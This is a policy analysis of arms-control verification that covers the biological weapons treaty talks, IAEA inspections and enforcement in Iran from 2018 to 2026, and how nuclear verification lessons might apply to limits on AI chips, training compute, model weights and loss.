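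People inside the program revealed far more than outside observers had. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left suspicious, although their hosts had cleaned up the sites and told cover stories. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and outsiders never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

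In Iraq, UN inspectors had more success in 1995 by tracking growth medium, the nutrients used to culture microbes. Iraq had imported about 39 tons, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tons of it. It soon admitted that it had produced germ weapons. The method depended on suppliers' records and on the exceptional powers that inspectors had after the Gulf War. It would not reveal a small program or one that made its own medium. Still, an input that civilians need only in modest amounts may be easier to account for than the weapon itself.

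### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi discoveries, BWC members began negotiating a legally binding inspection system in 1995. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the negotiating body, would have required each member to declare relevant activities soon after joining. Negotiators had not yet agreed even on the deadline, so the proposed 60 days was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By 2001 the chairman had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. It provided for declarations by biodefense programs and certain other facilities, random visits to check those declarations, and investigations of suspected violations.

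In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that further changes could not save it. He gave these reasons:

- Visits would not catch cheats, because so many legitimate sites have equipment that could make a weapon and a government could easily hide the work elsewhere.
- Inspectors might expose weaknesses in American biodefense and the trade secrets of drug companies.
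- The text could weaken the export controls that keep some equipment from suspect buyers.

European governments and other supporters of the draft accepted that no inspection system could give certainty in biology. They argued that a cheat would have to keep a false declaration consistent through repeated visits and would face an investigation if it made a mistake. They also noted that the draft already let the host control access to sensitive areas. Some independent experts thought the compromise gave hosts too much control, partly to satisfy Washington. Iran, China and several others had different objections, especially to export controls, and might not have accepted the final text either.

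Mahley was probably right that the visits would seldom find a hidden weapon, but he did not show that the alternative, a treaty with no visits, would be safer. The Soviet record supports both sides to some extent. Biopreparat's managers hid proof from visiting experts, but this took a large effort and the experts remained suspicious. The American concern about secrecy was easier to understand after September 2001, when the press revealed the CIA's bomblet tests and other secret defensive work. That concern also illustrates the problem of integration, because inspecting biological facilities exposes a great deal besides weapons.

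### The talks in 2026

BWC members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who follows the meetings, reported that the group agreed in February that a 2027 review conference should create another working group on compliance and verification. Even if the current group succeeds completely, more negotiations would follow, and there would be no inspectors for at least several years.

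The members disagree about what those negotiations should cover. Some insist that any verification must be legally binding, while others want to combine binding and voluntary measures. In February the United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many other delegations wanted to cover more of the treaty. Some of them want to include Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, so that they can challenge countries that refuse to export equipment to them.

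By late August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes, and the agreed parts lapse if the whole report fails. Guthrie identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" and objected to taking money from donors outside the treaty. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as still deeply contested.

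The last session was due to open on December 7, 2026, and delegates would have five days to finish. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, since it could cover investigations of alleged attacks and has no equivalent of Article X to argue over. But better investigations of attacks would do little to help find a weapons program before it is used.

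The United States has also proposed using artificial intelligence to help verify the BWC. It held an event on the idea in December 2025, but many aspects remained unresolved, according to CBW Events (2025). Software might spot unusual purchases or publications sooner than analysts, but it would need data that governments have not agreed to provide, and someone would still have to visit any laboratory it flagged.

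### How early a weapon becomes visible

Inspectors can catch a forbidden use in time only if it starts to look different from permitted work well before anyone gets hurt. A nerve agent program does so early, because making a Schedule 1 chemical outside the permitted facilities has no innocent explanation, and traces may remain in the equipment long afterward. A chlorine attack may look like water treatment until a crew loads the cylinder onto a helicopter, perhaps an hour before dropping it. How early a biological weapons program stands out depends on its size. A government preparing for war needs large plants, test sites and thousands of staff, any of whom might talk, whereas a small team could work unnoticed for years in a respectable laboratory.

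Early signs also help only if inspectors can go where the signs appear. Syria kept its hidden bombs away from the chemical factories that the OPCW routinely visits. A challenge inspection could have reached them only if a government had been willing to request one and had known where inspectors should look.

If the difference between permitted and prohibited use appears too late to prevent an attack, the rule has to work mainly by making attackers expect exposure and punishment. The speed of an investigation then matters almost as much as its proof. OPCW inspectors first reached the buildings in Douma two weeks after the attack, and the OPCW took almost five years to formally name the Syrian air force as the attacker.

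## Responding when limits are broken: Iran from 2018 to 2026

In Iran, unlike in Douma, inspectors usually knew within days or weeks that the government had exceeded a limit. The harder problem was deciding how other governments should respond.

Three sets of rules applied to Iran, and public debate often mixes them up:

- The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment, stocks and centrifuges in return for sanctions relief.
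- Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. It contains no caps, so enriching to 60 percent under inspection does not break it.
- Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching altogether. The deal lifted those resolutions, and Western governments hold that they came back into force in September 2025.

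### From compliance to 60 percent

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, says 16 consecutive IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was carrying out the deal, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. Critics of the deal broadly agreed that Iran was keeping to the caps. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, found Iran "largely adhering" to them, but also testing them. Iran had twice exceeded the 130-ton limit on heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors that produce plutonium, by less than a ton each time.

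President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, but he did not claim that Iran was exceeding the enrichment caps. The renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies, most of which left Iran despite European efforts to keep trade going. Iran stayed within the main caps for another year and then began to break them one at a time.

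| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stock passes 300 kg of hexafluoride | 300 kg |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Newer centrifuges begin adding to the stock | Research only |
| November 2019 | Enrichment at Fordow | None there until 2031 |
| January 2020 | Iran renounces all limits on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 machines |
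| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
| February 2021 | Iran ends the extra inspections | Inspections for 15 to 25 years |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent | 3.67 percent |

Iran called its early steps reversible and offered to undo them if it got its sanctions relief. It took the later steps after attacks. Parliament ordered 20 percent enrichment and an end to the extra inspections after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Talks to revive the deal nearly succeeded in 2022 but failed, partly because Iran wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into old uranium traces.

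By June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). That was nearly 49 times the deal's limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 percent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The Board based this finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, not on its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA linked the material and activities mainly to a program that had ended in the early 2000s.

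The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel started bombing that morning. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

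Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on September 9 on how inspections would resume. By then Britain, France and Germany had already started the deal's "snapback" procedure, which works like this:

1. A party to the deal tells the Security Council that another party is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place.
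3. If it does not, the old resolutions return automatically.

Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because stopping it required a vote to continue the relief, which other permanent members could veto. The Europeans could use the procedure only until it expired on October 18, 2025. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or clarified what had happened to its uranium.

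The resolutions took effect again on September 28. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and again order Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites but sent no report on the bombed ones. On November 20 the Board asked for regular reports on where the uranium was and how much there was. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

### War and a second referral

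American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Technical discussions were due the following week. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but the two sides have not reached a settlement.

The second war ended most of the remaining inspections. Between August 2025 and mid-February 2026, inspectors visited every undamaged facility except one, a reactor site in early construction that held no nuclear material. Since the February attacks, they have returned only to the Bushehr power plant. Some press reports say that inspectors have seen only Bushehr since June 2025, but those reports omit the earlier visits.

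On September 9, 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. China, Niger and Russia voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral rests on the June 2025 finding, so its legal basis is the old uranium traces and not the dispute over bombed sites. After the 2006 referral, Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions, but now they are likely to veto any. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

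### What the inspectors no longer know

In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment levels are also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors have never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant, and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though it has not found that Iran has done so.

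Much of the most highly enriched uranium probably survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, which diplomats have suggested is the tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February the agency used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble or removing uranium, but the images are not enough to determine which.

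The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge of this uranium because its record of each container now has a gap of almost 18 months. An old seal that is still intact would be useful evidence about its own container, but it could not account for any that are missing.

The IAEA has described most of what it would need to rebuild the record:

1. Iran sends a special report on its enriched uranium, with updated design information for the damaged plants.
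2. The two sides agree how inspectors can enter those plants safely.
3. Inspectors locate the containers, measure the contents and compare the results with the figures for June 2025.
4. Iran explains any difference, and inspectors test the explanation.

The last step could be the hardest. Suppose inspectors found 400 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium and Iran said the bombs had scattered the other 41, which would contain about one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to search the rubble for evidence that the material was there, and might never recover enough to be sure.

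Even a complete count of the uranium would leave the centrifuges unaccounted for. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them, so it would have to reconstruct more than five years of production largely from Iran's own records. According to Crisis Group, Grossi warned the Board as early as September 2021 that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had fallen sharply.

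Iran could produce weapon-grade uranium with a single cascade of centrifuges hidden in a small hall. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Rob Goldston calculates that 175 IR-6 centrifuges could turn Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade material for a bomb every 25 days. His figures imply that Iran would leave the tails, the uranium left over from the process, at about 20 percent enrichment, which wastes uranium but reduces the enrichment work. With the tails at 0.3 percent, the same cascade would need about seven weeks per bomb.

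### Iran's legal argument

Iran's mission in Vienna says Iran has neither terminated nor suspended its obligations under its safeguards agreement, and calls the delay temporary and in good faith. Najafi adds that Iran has a right to suspend those obligations but has not used it.

Citing the attacks, Iran argued in a November 2026 note to the Board that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that inspection reports could help its enemies choose targets. The United States, which sits on the Board and so learns what inspectors find, has threatened further strikes and offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that full verification must wait until the attacks end and there are credible assurances that they will not recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked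 Aggression’*.

In February 2026, the IAEA responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. Grossi has since pointed out that his staff work near the front lines in Ukraine under negotiated arrangements, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued in the FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Iran can evidently arrange inspections when it wants them, as at Bushehr.

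Iran's fear is reasonable. An exact list of where the surviving uranium is would help a government planning to bomb it, and the IAEA's members have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. But Iran's legal argument is weaker. Its safeguards agreement does not mention war, but it also has no clause suspending it in war, and it requires a special report when an unusual event may have caused a loss of material. International law can excuse a government from an obligation while it is physically impossible to carry out. That might cover a collapsed tunnel, but it is much harder to apply to the Isfahan plant's design documents, which the IAEA offered to examine in an office in Tehran.

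Iran also considers the snapback void. It says that the Security Council ended the old resolutions under the deal, and that the resolution containing the snapback procedure expired on October 18, 2025. The expiry argument is weak, since the 30-day snapback period had ended three weeks earlier. Iran's more serious objection, which Russia and China share, is that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure. No court has ruled on whether the snapback was valid, and governments apply or ignore the sanctions depending on which side they take.

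Iran has a stronger case for the steps it took in 2019. The deal records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be "grounds to cease performing its commitments under this JCPOA in whole or in part". That could release Iran from the deal's caps, but not from its separate duties under the safeguards agreement.

### Did the limits, the inspectors or the governments fail?

The caps worked at declared plants as long as both sides kept to the deal. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, stored about two thirds of its centrifuges and stayed under the enrichment limit until a year after the United States withdrew. Defenders of the deal can fairly say that its opponents ended a working restriction. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept cooperating as the expiry dates approached.

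Critics have a better argument about what the caps did not cover. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) points out that from 2015 to 2018, while the deal was in effect, the IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's secret past work. The agency later concluded that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, until 2018. Iran was therefore observing the enrichment caps while its declaration to the IAEA was incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* accepts that Iran violated its safeguards obligations, but stresses that the IAEA found no evidence of a current secret program.

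Inspectors were good at detecting breaches wherever they had access. Most breaches after 2019 were easy to detect because Iran announced them in advance. In a harder case, inspectors making an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023 found that Iran had connected two cascades differently from what it had declared. Swipe samples then showed particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA found no stock at that level. At Turquzabad, inspectors needed help from another government's intelligence. Israel publicly named the warehouse in 2018, and Iran had emptied it by the time inspectors took samples the next year. The samples still contained uranium particles, but the inspectors never found out where the contents went.

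Enforcement failed in two ways after the United States imposed the penalty for cheating in 2018, while Iran was still keeping to the caps. Iran lost most of its reward for restraint, and Washington had few new sanctions left to threaten when the real breaches began. The US withdrawal is the most likely reason the caps collapsed when they did, but it does not justify everything Iran did afterward. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) is right that 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium went far beyond any plausible civilian need. Enriching to 60 percent was also a poor choice for a government that wanted others to see its steps as reversible.

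The other failure was delay. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reported that Western governments dropped a planned rebuke in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring. The Europeans did not use snapback until more than four years after Iran reached 60 percent enrichment. They had reason to be cautious, because Iran tended to respond to censure by cutting access. In June 2022, for example, it removed 27 IAEA cameras after a critical resolution. For years, governments chose to preserve monitoring rather than punish Iran. By late 2025 they had punished it, and very little monitoring remained.

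The attacks did more against Iran's enrichment plants than diplomacy had since 2018. They destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be working, and in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair its bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But the attacks severely set back verification. Inspectors, who had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, lost track of the uranium that mattered most and could not make a visit to Isfahan that Iran had already accepted. Supporters of the strikes can answer that Iran had been reducing access since 2021 and might have stopped the inspections anyway. Iran is also responsible for how long the gap in inspections lasted, since it kept inspectors out of the bombed sites during months when they worked elsewhere in the country.

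The timing of the attacks has made it harder to bring inspectors back. Israel struck the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the second war began the day after a new IAEA report. The finding probably did not cause the first attack, which Israel had been preparing for months, but Iranian officials now present inspections as a prelude to bombing. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that on November 12, 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes.

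The uncertainty also covers sites that may not involve uranium. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, reported rapid construction at a fortified mountain site between Isfahan and Natanz. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could request access to the site.

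Grossi has proposed that Iran start with "technical and gradual measures" short of full inspection. Araghchi said in March 2026 that he had offered to dilute the 60 percent uranium, and in November he called giving it up a "red line". Araghchi's two positions are compatible, because diluted uranium could stay in Iran. But other governments could not confirm that Iran had diluted all of the 60 percent uranium unless inspectors first measured how much was left.

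## Deciding what to limit in AI

Governments have not yet settled what inspectors would look for under an AI agreement, whereas the inspectors who have lost track of Iran's uranium at least know exactly what they are looking for. An AI agreement could limit chips, training compute or model weights, and each would need a different kind of inspection.

Five properties of enriched uranium make limits on it workable. It is scarce, countable and slow to make. The amount stays the same unless somebody adds or removes some, and the enrichment level shows roughly how close it is to use in a bomb.

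| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Training compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, few factories make them | As scarce as the chips | Hard to make, easy to copy |
| Countable | By weight and grade | One by one | From chips and running time, or the developer's records | No, since copies can be hidden |
| Conserved | Yes | Yes, until they wear out | No, it leaves nothing to weigh | No |
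| Slow to make | Yes | Yes | Weeks or months for a large model | Slow to train, quick to copy |
| Graded by danger | Yes | Only by speed | Roughly, and less well each year | Only through tests of the model |

### Weights, chips and compute

Like enriched uranium, model weights are the product of a long industrial process, but they are easier to hide and copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers save the model repeatedly and spread it across many chips. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it had done so. In this respect weights are more like anthrax than uranium, since one hidden copy or sample is enough to restore the whole stock.

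Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a small cluster can run it afterwards. Barnett therefore argues that governments would find it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one that already exists.

Chips are much easier to count because they are physical objects that inspectors could number individually, as they do with reactor fuel assemblies. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers this supply chain more concentrated than uranium's.

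In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Such data centers may be hard to find, and a developer could link several small ones to train a single model.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Smugglers keep no public records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Chips also leave behind nothing like uranium particles, so a swipe sample would not reveal that a warehouse had once held them.

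Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for, because the same processor can analyze mammograms or train a model that writes cyberweapons. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, and training compute is closer to separative work, the work centrifuges do to enrich uranium.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why policymakers favor compute as a target: large training runs are detectable because they draw a lot of power, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and engineers can measure the work in operations.

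### A cap measured in operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order also set a compute threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds trigger duties but don't forbid anything, and Ansari points out that they rely on developers' own figures. Several proposed treaties would turn such a threshold into a cap.

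Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time needed to reach the cap follows from the number of chips:

1. Together, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.
3. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

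The method is the same one used to calculate breakout time. A government with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in about a month, which is as long as the IAEA allows for detecting missing highly enriched uranium.

Small errors in the chip count would matter less, because 1,000 chips missing from a site with 100,000 would need about eight years to complete the forbidden run.

### How the cap weakens

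Enriching uranium from 20 percent to weapon grade takes as much separative work today as it did in 1954. But the number of operations needed to train an AI model to a given capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods.

Suppose efficiency triples each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After two years, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The run would take 32 days instead of 290 on the 10,000 chips, and less than 11 months instead of eight years on the 1,000 missing chips. Both runs would also be legal, because they would stay far below the cap of 10^26 operations.

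An amount of compute that is safe when governments sign a treaty may later be enough to train a dangerous model, because better training methods reduce the compute needed. Better centrifuges created a similar problem in Iran, but they only did the separative work faster and did not reduce the amount required.

Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold each year. At the 60-fold rate, two years of progress would reduce the requirement 3,600-fold, and three chips could do in 290 days what had taken 10,000 chips.

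Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in a small experiment. They trained models with different combinations of public training methods and datasets from between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, which is slightly less than doubling each year.

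Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the run in the example, so progress at the leading companies could be quite different. Still, data might be the larger source of progress, and a treaty that restricted only research on algorithms would not cover it.

Barnett expects that as efficiency rises, governments would have to keep lowering the cap on declared training and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

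### Gains that a training cap misses

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how poor its predictions are. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

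OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released the figures, attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. The curve combines better methods with more compute, so it gives no new estimate of efficiency. A compute cap would have restrained only part of this progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. The blogger doubts this but concedes that the sample of code was small.

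A model can also become more capable without better pretraining. Reasoning models, for example, use more compute at inference to work through a problem in steps before answering. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training stages and reasoning.

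Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

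A treaty that caps all training compute would limit reinforcement learning but not inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats extra inference as a loophole in training thresholds. Barnett thinks the loophole may be manageable if dangerous capabilities require a lot of inference, because only large clusters could supply it and a treaty that tracks chips would already cover those clusters. This is a good reason to base an agreement on chips and use the training cap as an additional rule.

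### Limiting the result instead of the effort

OpenAI has proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific goal. On OpenAI's test, the model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken more than three years at the old pace but less than six months at the new one.

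A limit on loss resembles an enrichment cap more closely than a compute threshold does, because it applies to the product. A developer that found a way to train with less compute would still reach the limit at the same level of performance. But OpenAI acknowledges that companies test their models on different text, that reasoning adds capability without lowering loss, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

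Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed work on shared measures but said that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

Rival governments would also have difficulty verifying a limit on loss. An inspector can measure uranium directly, but to measure loss the inspector would need access to the model and a test that the developer had not seen. A cheating government could present a weaker model and hide the better one. Limits on loss therefore seem better suited to companies that already share information than to a treaty between adversaries.

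### Treaties built on compute

Barnett describes a regime based on a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. It has five main parts:

1. Governments ban training runs above a compute cap.
2. They move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only those data centers receive them.
4. They restrict research that would weaken the cap, including work on more efficient training and on training across scattered sites.
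5. They verify each other's compliance.

The scheme would cap training and ban possession of large clusters outside the monitored sites, whatever their owners used them for. Companies could keep running existing models.

The research restrictions would be the hardest part to accept. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The advisers of 1946 expected this kind of questioning to cause constant friction. Barnett thinks the task is easier because few people can advance the leading models. That advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research themselves. OpenAI says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

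Treaty members would also need a way to revise the cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators would adjust the cap. The tests would only have to show how much more efficient training had become, not identify every danger. Because such tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues would also leave a substantial safety margin.

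Even a limit based on a good measurement can become outdated if one member can block revisions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five arrangements: the IAEA, the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists. If training efficiency tripled each year, a one-year deadlock over a compute cap would have the same effect as tripling the cap.

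The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without passing a new law. A treaty could give a technical body similar power, or set a formula in advance. But governments may hesitate to join a treaty that others can tighten without their consent.

### Sharing the benefits

Wasil and colleagues also found that agreements attract members by offering them something. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes two similar proposals for AI:

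- Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modeled on Eisenhower's program, members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.
- Under the "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only a limited number of countries would have advanced AI. They would accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the others.

Critics object that such clubs could make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb.

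AI suppliers can rent out computing power over the internet and stop the service if a customer breaks the rules. Reactor exporters lacked this option; Canada, for example, could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India. Barnett favors remote access over selling chips to small buyers, mainly because it keeps the chips in a few large data centers. But a supplier could also cut off a customer for unrelated political reasons, and Iran's experience after 2018 would make any government wary of a benefit that another government can withdraw so easily.

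### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many researchers doubt that the lessons transfer. A nuclear weapon is one kind of device, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. These doubts apply especially to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", since the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for a material it can measure.

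Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, reveal approaches that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular nuclear rule would work for AI. Whether a rule would work depends on whether what it limits has the necessary properties, and chips have more of them than model weights do.

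Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. They see no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to treaties that regulate how models behave, but a weaker one to treaties that limit the number of chips, because counting chips is a physical measurement.

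Baker is more optimistic about verification, at least for rules on training that needs thousands of specialized chips. He argues that preparation could reduce each of the main obstacles to a level that governments have managed before:

- **Secrecy:** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath covers that hid their design.
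- **Cost:** His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, or about the same.
- **Lack of precedent:** The IAEA began with research reactors and gradually extended its inspections to other plants.

Baker also notes that the strongest inspection systems for nonproliferation, missile limits and test bans had no known major failures. That record is less reassuring now. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In Iran, inspectors needed Israeli intelligence to find the Turquzabad warehouse, even under the Additional Protocol. Good inspection methods did not protect either system once a government stopped cooperating.

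Vaynman and Volpe expect AI's wide use to make governments reluctant to admit inspectors. Baker's focus on large training runs helps, because inspectors could ignore most computers. But one data center may serve banks, hospitals and an army at the same time, so inspectors would still need a way to check the chips without seeing customers' data.

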